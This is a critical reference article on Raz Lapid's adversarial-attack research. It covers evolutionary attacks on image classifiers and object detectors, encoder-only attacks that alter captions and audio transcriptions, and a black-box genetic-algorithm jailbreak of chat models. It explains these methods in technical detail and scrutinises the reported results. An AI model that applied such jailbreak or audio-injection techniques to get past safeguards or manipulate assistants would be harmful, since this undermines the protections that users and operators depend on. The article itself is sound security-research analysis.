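# Raz Lapid's research on attacking vision and language models with limited access

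## Lapid's work and the case for evolutionary search

Raz Lapid is an Israeli computer scientist who works on the security of machine-learning systems. Since 2022 he and his co-authors have published a series of attacks on image classifiers, object detectors, image-captioning systems, chat models and language models that take sound as input, all designed for an attacker with only limited access to the target. He did his doctorate at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev from 2021 to 2024 under Moshe Sipper, who specializes in evolutionary computation and co-authored all six attacks that this reference covers. Most of the attack papers, the latest from December 2025, also list DeepKeep, an AI security company in Tel Aviv, as Lapid's affiliation. His website now lists his job as Staff AI Security Researcher at the software company Intuit.

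DeepKeep sells protection against attacks of this kind. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *deepkeep* page, the company was founded in 2021 and offers real-time attack detection, vulnerability assessment and model hardening. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists evasion (altering an input so that a model errs) among the risks that make the company's platform necessary. DeepKeep therefore stands to gain when such attacks look dangerous. This is a reason to check what each paper counts as a success, though it does not make the measured results wrong.

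### Adversarial examples and levels of access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or unwanted output. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, define the term for image classifiers. The classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class c. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. If y is the correct class, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example when

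argmax_c f_c(x′) ≠ y, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the correct class no longer scores highest, and the alteration stays within the perturbation bound ε. In this paper, as in the later captioning and audio attacks, ε limits the change to any single pixel value or audio sample. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 6 means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 6. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Captions and chat replies are not drawn from a fixed list of classes, so attacks on captioning and chat models needed their own criteria for success.

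The usual way to find x′ is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases a chosen quantity. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient exactly by working backwards through the network's layers (backpropagation). A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and each exchange is called a query. A gray-box attacker knows one part of the system. In the captioning and audio attacks, that part is the encoder, which turns an image or a sound into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that a language model then works from.

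An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their ability to query it. Slides by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology list query access under the attacker's capabilities and put knowledge under its own heading. The captioning attack needs the encoder's weights but sends no queries to the full system during its search, while the attack on chat models needs no weights but sends tens of thousands of queries.

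Black-box attacks also differ in how much of the model's output the attacker can see. In the 2022 paper, Lapid and colleagues call a black box "light" when the model returns its confidence in each class and "dark" when it returns only the final label. An attacker who sees scores can learn from failed attempts. If the logit of the correct class drops from 9.0 to 8.6, for example, the last change helped. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell which failed attempts came closer to success. QuEry Attack, the method in that paper, requires logits, and Lapid and colleagues close by calling for tests of evolution against a fully black-box model. The group's attack on object detectors also needs confidence scores, and Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) acknowledge in *Patch of Invisibility* that an attacker may not always get them.

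A chat model that returns only text gives an attacker less information than a model that returns scores, but more than one that returns only a label. In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) get a graded score from this text by embedding each reply and measuring how close it is to the embedding of a reply they want.

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) assumes more attacker access than the group's other black-box work. Its attack, AttaXAI, targets explanation maps, which show how much each pixel influenced a classifier's answer. The attacker receives the map and the class scores at every query. For the simplest of the five explanation methods tested, the map is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels, so the attacker sees gradient information even though the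 search never steps along the gradient.

### The genetic algorithm

Black-box attackers had two main options before evolutionary methods. They could train a substitute model, attack it using its gradients and hope the attack also worked on the target, or they could estimate the target's gradient from its scores. The 2022 paper argues that substitutes take too much computation to train and often differ too much from the target.

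A genetic algorithm does without both. It keeps a population of candidates and improves it over many rounds, or generations. QuEry Attack and Open Sesame both follow the standard loop:

1. **Initialise.** The algorithm creates n candidates, largely at random. A candidate may be an altered copy of an image or a string of tokens, the word fragments from which language models build text.
2. **Evaluate.** It sends the candidates to the target and computes a fitness for each from the answers. In these papers lower is usually better.
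3. **Select.** It draws k candidates at random and makes the fittest of them a parent. This is tournament selection.
4. **Recombine.** It cuts two parents at the same randomly chosen place or places and swaps the pieces, which gives two offspring. This is crossover.
5. **Mutate.** It changes a small part of an offspring at random, for instance by shifting the colour of a square of pixels or by replacing a token.
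6. **Keep the best.** It copies one or more of the fittest candidates unchanged into the next generation, so that a good find does not get lost. This is elitism.
7. **Repeat.** It returns to step 2 until an attack succeeds or the generations run out.

The tournament size k controls how greedy the search is. QuEry Attack draws 25 candidates per tournament from a population of 70, so the best candidate enters about 36 per cent of tournaments and wins each one it enters. Open Sesame draws two from populations of 10 to 30, so the best candidate enters only 7 to 20 per cent. A greedier search converges faster but loses variety sooner.

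Tournament selection uses only the ranking of the candidates, not how far apart their scores are, and the algorithm never needs a gradient.

### The evolution strategy

AttaXAI and the detector patch attack use a different kind of evolutionary algorithm, an evolution strategy, which keeps a single point z and tests random variations around it. In the detector attack, z is a list of 120 numbers that an image generator turns into the patch, so a small change to z gives a slightly different picture.

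At each step the attacker samples n random directions ε₁, …, εₙ from a standard normal distribution. (These have nothing to do with the perturbation bound ε.) The attacker then scores each variation z + σεᵢ, where σ sets how far the variations stray, and calls the result Lᵢ. The estimate of the gradient is

g ≈ (1/nσ) Σ Lᵢ εᵢ,

and the search moves the point against it, z ← z − αg, with step size α.

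A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two sampled directions, +1 and −1, have scores of 5 and 3. The formula gives (5 − 3)/(2 × 0.1) = 10. The score rises by about 10 per unit to the right, so a search for a low score moves left. With many dimensions, the sum weights each direction by its score, and components that don't affect the score tend to cancel out.

Tamam and colleagues give the general derivation. The method uses the average loss over random variations around z, J(z) = E[L(z + σε)], instead of the loss at z. The gradient of that average equals E[L · ∇ log π], where π is the probability density of the samples and the derivative is taken with respect to its centre z. For a normal distribution, ∇ log π at the sample z + σε is ε/σ, and substituting this gives the formula above. The only derivative left is that of the attacker's own noise distribution,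 which the attacker knows, so the target only has to supply scores.

So an evolution strategy needs no access to the model's gradient, but it does estimate one. The *Patch of Invisibility* paper reflects both sides of this. Lapid and colleagues call their method gradient-free, yet one of its parts bears the heading "Adversarial gradient estimation", and they hand the estimate to Adam, a standard optimiser for gradient descent. (Their pseudocode leaves out both the previous point and the minus sign. The fuller update equation later in the paper has them.)

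The estimate is rough. According to the paper, measuring the slope along each of the 120 coordinates would take two queries per coordinate, or 240 per step. The experiments used between 50 and 110 samples instead, which makes each step noisier but requires fewer queries.

### Why evolution, and at what price

The group has argued for evolutionary algorithms several times. In *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*, Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues (2023) write that the advantages of these algorithms include relying less on a known or discoverable gradient and requiring fewer assumptions about the problem. This matters for attacks because the owners of commercial systems rarely release the weights, which an attacker needs for backpropagation. In an entry for a competition on human-competitive results, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper described attacks on real-world systems as far harder than white-box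 attacks and evolutionary algorithms as well suited to them.

Another argument concerns defences that hide gradients. Some of these pass every image through a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression, before it reaches the classifier. A genetic algorithm never computes derivatives, so their absence does not hinder it. *GenAttack* (2018), which also used a genetic algorithm, had already claimed robustness to such defences.

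The 2022 paper also criticizes earlier black-box attacks that estimate gradients from scores, arguing that hidden gradients can mislead them too. That objection applies at least partly to the group's own evolution strategies. Averaging over many nearby variations smooths out small-scale roughness that would throw off an exact gradient. But if a defence made the scores flat across all those variations, the estimate would contain only noise. That defence would also stop a genetic algorithm, since all the candidates would tie.

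Evolutionary searches are also easy to run in parallel, because the members of a generation do not depend on one another, though this saves time without reducing the number of queries. Tamam and colleagues add that evolution strategies can often get past local optima, settings that beat all their neighbours without being the best overall. This is probably true of small dips, which the averaging smooths away, but less obvious for large ones, since the method still moves downhill from its current point.

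Plain gradient descent also does not work on the text input of chat models, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Lapid and colleagues point this out in *Open Sesame*, and add that white-box attacks on large language models take a great deal of memory. A genetic algorithm can work with discrete tokens because it swaps one for another. However, the same paper cites a successful white-box attack that uses a modified gradient method.

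None of these advantages is unique to evolution among gradient-free searches. Square Attack, which uses random search, shares most of them and also needs few queries. QuEry Attack takes the striped patterns of its first generation and the square shape of its mutations from Square Attack. It takes experiments to show whether populations and crossover add anything.

The main drawback is the number of queries. QuEry Attack has a cap of 42,000 queries per image on two collections of small images and 84,000 on the larger photographs of ImageNet, although most of its attacks finish far sooner. AttaXAI has a budget of 50,000 for each pair of images. Open Sesame uses 50,000 to 150,000 in one search because it tries every candidate on 50 requests in each of 100 generations. The detector attack has a budget of 110,000, based on 110 variations at each of 1,000 steps. This counts each variation once,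 but the pseudocode averages its score over a set of images, so the detector may have processed many more inputs. Open Sesame and the detector patch are universal attacks, so the result of one search can be reused on many inputs, whereas QuEry Attack needs a new search for every image.

When part of the target is public, an attacker can use gradients instead of evolutionary search. *I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023) and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) assume that the attacker has a copy of the encoder and can easily compute the exact gradient. Both attacks use projected gradient descent, which steps along the gradient and then trims the change to within ε.

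| Attack | Target | What the attacker sees | Search method | Real gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuEry Attack (2022) | Image classifiers | Logits | Genetic algorithm | No |
| AttaXAI (2022) | Explanation maps of image classifiers | Class scores and the map | Evolution strategy | No, estimated from scores |
| Detector patch (2023) | Object detectors | Detections with confidence scores | Evolution strategy | No, estimated from scores |
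| Captioning attack (2023) | Image-captioning model | The whole image encoder, not the language model | Projected gradient descent | Yes, the encoder's |
| Open Sesame (2023) | Chat models | Text replies only | Genetic algorithm | No |
| Audio attack (2025) | Audio-language model | The whole audio encoder, not the language model | Projected gradient descent | Yes, the encoder's |

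## Evolving images that fool classifiers and object detectors

QuEry Attack is an untargeted attack on image classifiers. It follows the general loop of the genetic algorithm, but has its own starting images, methods of changing them and fitness function.

### How QuEry Attack works

The search begins with 70 copies of the image, each overlaid with a different random pattern of vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within a stripe, the attack shifts each colour channel by +ε or −ε. The stripes come from Square Attack, whose developers found them especially effective against convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters.

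Mutation picks a random square, pushes each colour channel inside it up or down by 2ε, and trims the result so that no value ends up more than ε from the original. A value at −ε therefore either stays there or jumps to +ε. The squares nominally start at 10 per cent of the image, and this share halves after 40 queries, again after 200, and so on until the eighth halving at 32,000. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the side of the square shrinks from about 71 pixels to 4.

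For crossover, the attack arranges each parent's pixels in a line, picks two random positions and swaps everything between them. If the line runs row by row, each offspring receives a horizontal band from the other parent. Lapid and colleagues also tried a single cutting point, which did worse. Each of 23 pairs of parents contributes one unchanged offspring and mutated copies of both offspring to the next generation. The attack also keeps the best candidate from the old generation, which brings the total back to 70.

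The fitness of a candidate x̂, which the search tries to lower, is

fitness(x̂) = f_y(x̂) − max_{c≠y} f_c(x̂) + λ‖x̂ − x‖₂.

The first two terms measure how far the logit of the correct class y exceeds the highest logit of any other class. The last term penalizes distance from the original image. It is the square root of the summed squared changes, multiplied by a weight λ, which is 1 in the experiments.

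In an invented example, a small image of a cat has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and ε = 6. The stripes cover the whole image, so each of its 3,072 values has moved by 6/255, and the distance is 6/255 × √3072, or about 1.3. The classifier gives this candidate a logit of 5.2 for "cat" and 4.7 for "dog", its closest rival, so the fitness is 5.2 − 4.7 + 1.3 = 1.8. Mutation then flips one square, and the logits change to 4.8 for "cat" and 5.0 for "dog". The fitness falls to 4.8 − 5.0 + 1.3 = 1.1, and the search stops because the label has changed to "dog", even though the fitness is still positive. If "cat" had stayed ahead by 0.2, the fitness would have been 1.5, and the new candidate would have had a better chance than its parent of winning the next tournament.

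The penalty is the same before and after the mutation, because a value at +ε is as far from the original as one at −ε. Lapid and colleagues added the penalty to favour images closer to the original. With stripes over the whole image, however, nearly all candidates are equally far away, so it can hardly affect their ranking. (Their pseudocode can also be read as adding just one stripe per colour channel. In that case the distances would differ and the penalty would matter.)

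### How much evolution adds

The most informative comparison is with Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020. It uses the same stripes and squares, but it is a random search that keeps only one candidate and has no crossover. It tries a random square and keeps the change only if the score improves.

Lapid and colleagues ran both attacks on 200 correctly classified images from each of ImageNet, CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The results below are for the smallest ε tested on each dataset.

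| Images and classifier | ε | QuEry Attack: success, median queries | Square Attack: success, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 6 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16-BN | 6 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |
| CIFAR10, Inception-v3 | 6 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 6 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 |
| CIFAR10, VGG-16-BN | 6 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 |
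| MNIST, small network | 60 | 93.5%, 72 | 93.0%, 77 |

QuEry Attack and Square Attack perform almost equally on ImageNet. Their success rates differ by at most two images out of 200, and QuEry Attack's median query count ranges from 15 per cent below Square Attack's to 5 per cent above it. The gaps on CIFAR10 are larger. QuEry Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 24 more images than Square Attack and VGG-16-BN on 14 more, but it fooled Inception-v3 on nine fewer.

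One reason to doubt the CIFAR10 wins is that Square Attack did better against Inception-v3 under a tighter limit on changes to the image, succeeding 95.5 per cent of the time at ε = 6 but 89.5 per cent at ε = 24. Every image within 6 of the original is also within 24, so the looser limit should allow at least as many successes. Similarly, on MNIST it succeeded 93 per cent of the time at ε = 60 but 86 per cent at ε = 80. Something in the set-up probably made it fail on some images. Lapid and colleagues complain about buggy software and broken links in this field, and they also had trouble with another rival, AdversarialPSO. They could run it only on the networks it was written for, and copied those results into the rows for the other models. Only its ImageNet results on Inception-v3 allow a like-for-like comparison. It succeeded there 95 per cent of the time at ε = 6, with a median of 285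 queries.

The query counts also show how little evolution took place. The starting population uses the first 70 queries, so a median below 70 means that at least half the attacks succeeded before any selection, crossover or mutation. This was the case in 18 of the 26 combinations of images, model and ε, including every ImageNet test at ε = 12 or more. At ε = 24, the first striped image was enough in at least half the attacks on each of the three ImageNet models, giving a median of one query, compared with five for Square Attack. Since no evolution had happened by then, the gap must come from differences in the stripes, the implementation or how queries were counted.

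Evolution did contribute at ε = 6, but only briefly, since even the slowest median, 741 queries, falls in the eleventh of 600 possible generations. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that the stripes "proved highly potent" and that attacks sometimes succeed during initialisation. They report no experiment that keeps the 70 striped images and the squares but removes crossover, or that restarts Square Attack from the best of 70 striped images. Without one, the fairest reading is that breeding a population saves few queries on ImageNet, if any, and that its benefit on CIFAR10 is uncertain.

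The attack also has to be repeated for each target model. Only 12.5 per cent of the ImageNet images that fooled VGG-16-BN at ε = 6 also fooled Inception-v3, though this rose to 59 per cent at ε = 24. All the classifiers were convolutional networks, which stripes and squares work well against. Lapid and colleagues did not test vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

### Tests against defended classifiers

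Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack on Inception-v3 with three gradient-hiding defences that simplify an image before the model classifies it. The defences were JPEG compression, a reduction to 3 bits per colour value, and smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. At ε = 6, the attack still succeeded on 99.5 per cent of ImageNet images against each defence and on 93.5 to 99 per cent of CIFAR10 images.

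As expected, the missing gradient did not hinder the attack, and most of these defences even made it faster. The attack needed a median of 428 queries on undefended CIFAR10 images, but only 287 with JPEG compression, 72 with fewer bits and 6 with smoothing. The loss of detail probably helped by leaving the classifier less sure of its answer to begin with. Smoothing, for example, averages over a window of 5 pixels, which removes much of the detail from an image only 32 pixels wide. Only JPEG compression on ImageNet slowed the search, from 276 queries to 311.

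Adversarial training, a stronger defence, adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the classifier learns to classify them correctly, usually up to some chosen ε. The group tested QuEry Attack on two such models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, and raised the query limits to 84,000 on CIFAR10 and 126,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR10 the attack succeeded on 94.5 per cent of images at ε = 18 and 85 per cent at ε = 12. On ImageNet it succeeded on 98 per cent at ε = 12 and 93.5 per cent at ε = 6.

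That conclusion depends on the choice of ε, and the paper does not give the values for which the models were trained. RobustBench's standard bounds are 8 for CIFAR10 and 4 for ImageNet. If the two models were trained to those bounds, as is usual for RobustBench models, every attack in this test used an ε 1.5 to 3 times as large. The results would then show that the protection weakens outside the range it was built for, but not how well the models hold up inside it. The training still increased the number of queries the attack needed. At ε = 6 on ImageNet, the median was 1,187 queries, compared with 77 to 276 on the three undefended models.

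### Changing the explanation instead of the answer

AttaXAI changes the explanation map that accompanies a classifier's prediction while keeping the prediction nearly the same. Tamam and colleagues took pairs of random images, 100 for each setting, and altered the first image until its map resembled the map of the second. The attack minimizes a fitness value, which is a weighted sum of the difference between the two maps and the change in the classifier's output. The top class stayed the same in all the attacks, and many runs stopped improving after about 25,000 of their 50,000 queries. The fitness has no term for keeping the image close to the original. With the VGG16 network on ImageNet, the paper's measure of change to the image rose from 0.010 after 10,000 queries to 0.033 after 50,000, while the difference between the maps shrank by only a third. Tamam and colleagues also set no threshold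 for success, and they concede that a smaller difference between maps does not always make a more convincing forgery. Because the attacker needs the map at every query, the attack works only on systems that show users their explanations.

### A patch that hides people

Object detectors draw a box around each thing they find in a picture and give it a confidence score. *Patch of Invisibility* describes an attack on them called BBNP, for Black-Box Naturalistic Patch. It aims to make a universal patch, a single picture that stops the detector from finding the people in many different images. The patch is in plain sight and no ε limits its pixels, but it is meant to pass as an ordinary picture.

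Lapid and colleagues search for such a patch by varying the roughly 120 input numbers of an image generator (the paper gives both 120 and 128), rather than the patch's 196,608 pixel values (256 by 256 pixels in three colours). The generator, BigGAN, is a network that learned from ImageNet to produce realistic pictures. To test each variation, they paste the generated picture onto the images and read the detector's scores. The small search space suits their evolution strategy because its estimate of the gradient becomes noisier as the number of dimensions grows.

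For every detected person, the main part of the fitness multiplies the detector's confidence that the box contains an object by its confidence that the object is a person. A patch that lowers these scores from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.6 reduces the product from 0.72 to 0.30. Lowering the first score alone worked less well in the group's tests. Two other terms affect how the patch looks. One penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the other uses an ordinary image classifier, which the attacker runs locally, to keep the patch recognisable as a member of some class. Without that classifier, the patches often became abstract shapes.

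The search also keeps each input number between −10 and 10. This limit is loose because generators of this kind normally receive numbers from a standard normal distribution, which rarely go beyond 3 in either direction. Lapid and colleagues chose it by looking at the results, as a compromise between natural appearance and attack strength. An early version of the paper also reports that a population of 70 gave a lower loss than larger ones, the opposite of what the group had expected. They attribute this to a noisier estimate making the search explore more.

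The group tested the patch digitally on five detectors. With the patch in the images, YOLOv5s's precision score for people fell from 94.0 to 28.6. L-DETR, a detector built on the transformer design, was the most resistant of the five, but its score fell from 95.4 to 57.3. Lapid and colleagues report that on every detector, BBNP beat all five black-box attacks they compared it with.

The comparison with two white-box attacks is more mixed. BBNP beat both on L-DETR, but only one of the two on YOLOv5s and on SSD-L, although the paper's text suggests a clearer win. Where BBNP did beat a white-box attack, that attack was probably limited by its settings or by what it was designed to optimise, since a white-box attacker has the exact gradient as well as everything a black-box attacker knows.

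The group surveyed 40 people on whether the patches look natural, and it presents their answers as evidence of realism. A real attack would also need a printed patch to work despite changes of light, angle and distance. An early version of the paper called the patches physical and stated that they "can be printed and used in the real world". It included photographs in which a patch hid a person from the small detectors Tiny-YOLOv3 and Tiny-YOLOv4 in low light, and from Tiny-YOLOv3 in bright light as well. The latest version has dropped the word "physical" from its title, reports no physical test and leaves real-world settings to future work, listing patch size, material, movement and lighting among the open problems. The photographs show that a printed patch can work in a particular scene, but how often it would work is unknown. The scores above apply only to patches pasted into image files.

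### Lapid's detectors of adversarial images

Lapid has also worked on defence, mainly on detecting adversarial images. In *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues (2024) protect systems that distinguish real faces from faked ones, without changing those systems. They compute an explanation map for each face, turn the face and its map into embeddings, and train a small classifier to tell attacked images from clean ones. The attacked training images all come from one white-box attack, projected gradient descent, and the tests add other attacks, including Square Attack.

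This design relies on the maps that AttaXAI can forge. Tamam and colleagues had written that their AttaXAI results raise questions about detectors based on explanations. The five attacks that Pinhasov and colleagues describe are all meant to change the deepfake detector's verdict, not to forge the map.

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) introduces U-CAN, a later detector that doesn't use explanation maps. U-CAN attaches small extra networks to a classifier's inner layers without changing the classifier's own weights. Trained only on clean images, these networks learn to place images of the same class close together and different classes far apart. An adversarial image should then land away from the centre of any class, where an existing detection method can spot it more easily.

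The group measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. One test used AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes Square Attack, at ε = 16. Averaged over three image collections and three classifiers, a method called Deep Neural Rejection scored 78.7 on its own and 86.0 with U-CAN. But against a simple one-step gradient attack, U-CAN scored 84.6, slightly below the 85.8 of feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image. The same kind of simplification had failed to stop QuEry Attack.

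An F1 score of 86.0 is also less impressive than it looks. If half the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags everything scores 66.7, and many of the results for Deep Neural Rejection alone are close to that. Mizrahi and colleagues also picked the alarm threshold that gave the best F1 in each experiment. A defender who doesn't know which images are attacks could not do this, so the score in practice would probably be lower.

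All four attacks in the published U-CAN experiments targeted the classifier, and none also tried to evade the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers who take the detector into account could get past ten earlier detection methods. Lapid, Almog Dubin and Sipper addressed how to make detectors resilient in a separate paper, *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024).

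## Attacking captioning and audio models through their encoder

A model that describes pictures or answers spoken questions usually pairs an encoder with a language model that writes the text. Good encoders are expensive to train, so developers often start from a public one. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PA-Attack* that the vision-language models LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL pair a shared encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, with different language models. Qwen2-Audio joins the encoder from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper to the language model Qwen-7B, as Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*.

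An attacker can exploit this even when the language model is private, because the model gets all its information about the picture or sound from the encoder. If an altered photograph of a dog has the same embedding as a photograph of a lamp, the language model can't identify the dog. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can prepare the altered image without contacting the product. Attacking the encoder also takes little compute because it is small. In the four open models that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) studied in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the encoder held only 1.6 to 18 per cent of the parameters.

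Others had attacked captioning models this way before Lapid and Sipper. *Mimic and Fool* (2019) altered images so that their features imitated those of another image, which fooled two captioning models and a question-answering model. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used only the visual model and claimed to be the first gray-box attack on captioning. *I See Dead People* uses a simple procedure to attack a newer type of encoder, the vision transformer. Lapid and Sipper contrast their attack with an earlier gray-box attack that had to train a separate network to generate the alterations.

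### The captioning attack

The attack compares embeddings by their cosine similarity,

CS(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, because length does not count. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0.

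Let f be the encoder, x the original image and x′ the altered one. The untargeted attack minimizes

CS(f(x), f(x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖₂,

which pushes the embedding away from the original. The targeted attack picks a second image x_t, whose caption the attacker wants, and minimizes

1 − CS(f(x_t), f(x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖₂.

Both versions stay within the bound ε, and the last term, with λ = 0.1, also keeps the overall change small.

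The search uses projected gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, not evolution, and sends no queries to the full system. Lapid and Sipper run the language model only afterwards, to check the resulting caption. *AICAttack* (2024), by contrast, attacks captioning models with an evolutionary algorithm called differential evolution.

The untargeted attack can't start its search from the exact original, because the similarity is at its maximum there and its gradient is zero. Zini and colleagues, whose attack measures squared distance instead of cosine similarity, avoid the same problem by first adding a tiny amount of random noise.

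### The test on ViT-GPT2

Lapid and Sipper tested the attack on ViT-GPT2, which they describe as the most-used captioning model on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It joins a vision transformer to the language model GPT-2. They used 1,000 random photographs from the Flickr30k collection, after filtering out those that the model already captioned badly. They used CLIP, a model that can compare pictures with text, to score how well each caption matched its image.

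| ε | Untargeted: no attack → attack | Targeted: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 → 0.166 | 0.261 → 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 → 0.155 | 0.329 → 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.279 → 0.182 | 0.301 → 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 → 0.189 | 0.286 → 0.134 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, ε = 0.05 corresponds to about 13 on the 0–255 scale, and ε = 0.3 to about 77. A change of 77 is hard to call imperceptible.

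The "no attack" scores should be nearly the same in every row, since ε makes no difference to an unaltered image, but they range from 0.261 to 0.364. Chance can't account for this, because scores vary by about 0.03 from one image to the next, so the average of 1,000 random images should be off by only about 0.001. Something else about the images or the scoring must have changed between rows, and the paper does not explain what.

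This makes the rows hard to compare. Lapid and Sipper note that a larger ε did not lead to lower scores, and suggest that visible distortions make the model more cautious about giving wrong descriptions. But the rows may not measure the same thing, or the search may have made poor use of the larger ε.

The drop within each row is better evidence. It ranges from 0.073 to 0.175, which is large given that unattacked captions score only about 0.3. Part of the drop may not come from the attack, though, because the paper describes the "no attack" score as the match between the image and its human caption, not the model's own. The paper also gives no score for randomly chosen captions, which would show how close the attacked captions come to being unrelated to the picture.

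Another problem with the targeted scores is that they show the captions matched the original picture less closely, but not whether they matched the intended one. Lapid and Sipper write that the model often produced the exact target caption, but they don't give a count.

Zini and colleagues measured success rates by attacking the encoders of four newer open models, using 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. A small language model judged whether the resulting descriptions meant the same thing. At ε = 0.05, between 93.0 and 99.8 per cent of the untargeted attacks changed the description. Targeted attacks succeeded 41 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision, 26 per cent on FastVLM, 9 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 2 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling ε raised the rate to 25 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL but had no effect on the rate for Phi-3.5-Vision. The untargeted figures may be somewhat inflated,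 because the study had no random-noise control to show how often the judge would report a change anyway. Even so, making these models misdescribe a picture is clearly much easier than choosing what they describe instead. *Ask, Attend, Attack* likewise argues that earlier gray-box attacks on captioning lose meaning during the search, which limits their targeted performance.

Untargeted attacks can also work with much smaller changes. Mei and colleagues limited theirs to 2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a simple attack on the cosine similarity of one summary embedding cut a standard caption score from 115.5 to 41.3. Their own method cut it to 6.1. It changes the embeddings of all the image patches, concentrates on the patches that matter most to the encoder, and steers the embeddings towards the average of a group of dissimilar pictures. Accuracy on one set of questions about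 images fell less, from 74.5 to 33.9 per cent.

### The Hugging Face test

Lapid and Sipper also sent adversarial images to the copy of ViT-GPT2 that Hugging Face hosts. They did not know how the company ran the model or whether it had made changes, but the hosted copy gave the same captions as their local one. They don't report how many images they sent.

The test shows that the alterations can survive an upload and any processing the service applies, but not that they carry over to a different model, because the hosted copy was a version of the model Lapid and Sipper already had. All of ViT-GPT2 is public, so a real attacker could also have used the language model's gradients. Lapid and Sipper left them out to imitate an attack on a system whose language model is private.

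### One sound for many speakers

The captioning attack needs a new search for every image. Ziv and colleagues applied the same threat model to sound in December 2025 and made the attack universal, so one perturbation works on recordings of many speakers.

The attacker first has a speech synthesiser say the chosen phrase and passes the recording through the encoder. This gives a target H, a sequence of embeddings, one for each short stretch of sound. The attacker then looks for a single perturbation δ that brings the embeddings of other recordings close to H:

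minimize the average over recordings x of L(E(x + δ), H), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here E includes both the encoder and the step that converts the waveform into a spectrogram (a chart of how strong each frequency is over time). The loss L is 1 minus the cosine similarity, computed for each stretch of sound and then averaged. The perturbation therefore has to reproduce the whole phrase in the right order, not just its overall character. With ε = 0.02, each sample of the waveform can change by at most 2 per cent of the maximum amplitude.

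Ziv and colleagues used clearly read English speech to train three perturbations, one for each of three phrases. They then added each perturbation to 1,000 recordings from each of three other datasets and fed the results to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | A threat to delete the user's data |
|---|---|---|---|
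| Telephone-style speech, three accents | 78.1 | 97.7 | 92.0 |
| Harder read speech | 79.4 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| One-second words | 61.0 | 85.5 | 93.6 |
| Average | 72.8 | 92.6 | 91.5 |

Random noise of the same maximum strength never produced a target phrase, so the successes were not due to chance. The wake phrase did worst, even though alternative spellings of "Qwen" counted as correct. Ziv and colleagues suggest that the one-second recordings were too short for it and had too narrow a range of speech sounds. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the longest phrase did best on the same recordings.

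An attack counted as successful when the model's transcription matched the target phrase, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. This shows that the model transcribed the speech incorrectly, but not that an assistant would then unlock a door. The paper presents the third phrase as a way of manipulating the assistant, but the transcription represents the user's speech, so a threat in it would appear to come from the user.

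Ziv and colleagues also conclude that safety measures in or after the language model are insufficient against such attacks. Their experiments don't test whether this is true of safety training, because none of the three target phrases is a request that a model would normally refuse. The attack is designed to make the model respond as if someone had spoken the target phrase, so if the phrase were a harmful request, the model could still refuse it.

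Over 1,000 steps, attacking only the encoder used half the memory of an attack through the whole model and took about two minutes instead of seven and a half. But the paper gives no success rate for the full-model attack, so it is unclear whether attacking only the encoder is less effective. Ziv and colleagues ran the encoder attack for 30,000 steps, which would take about an hour at the measured speed, and the full-model attack might need fewer steps.

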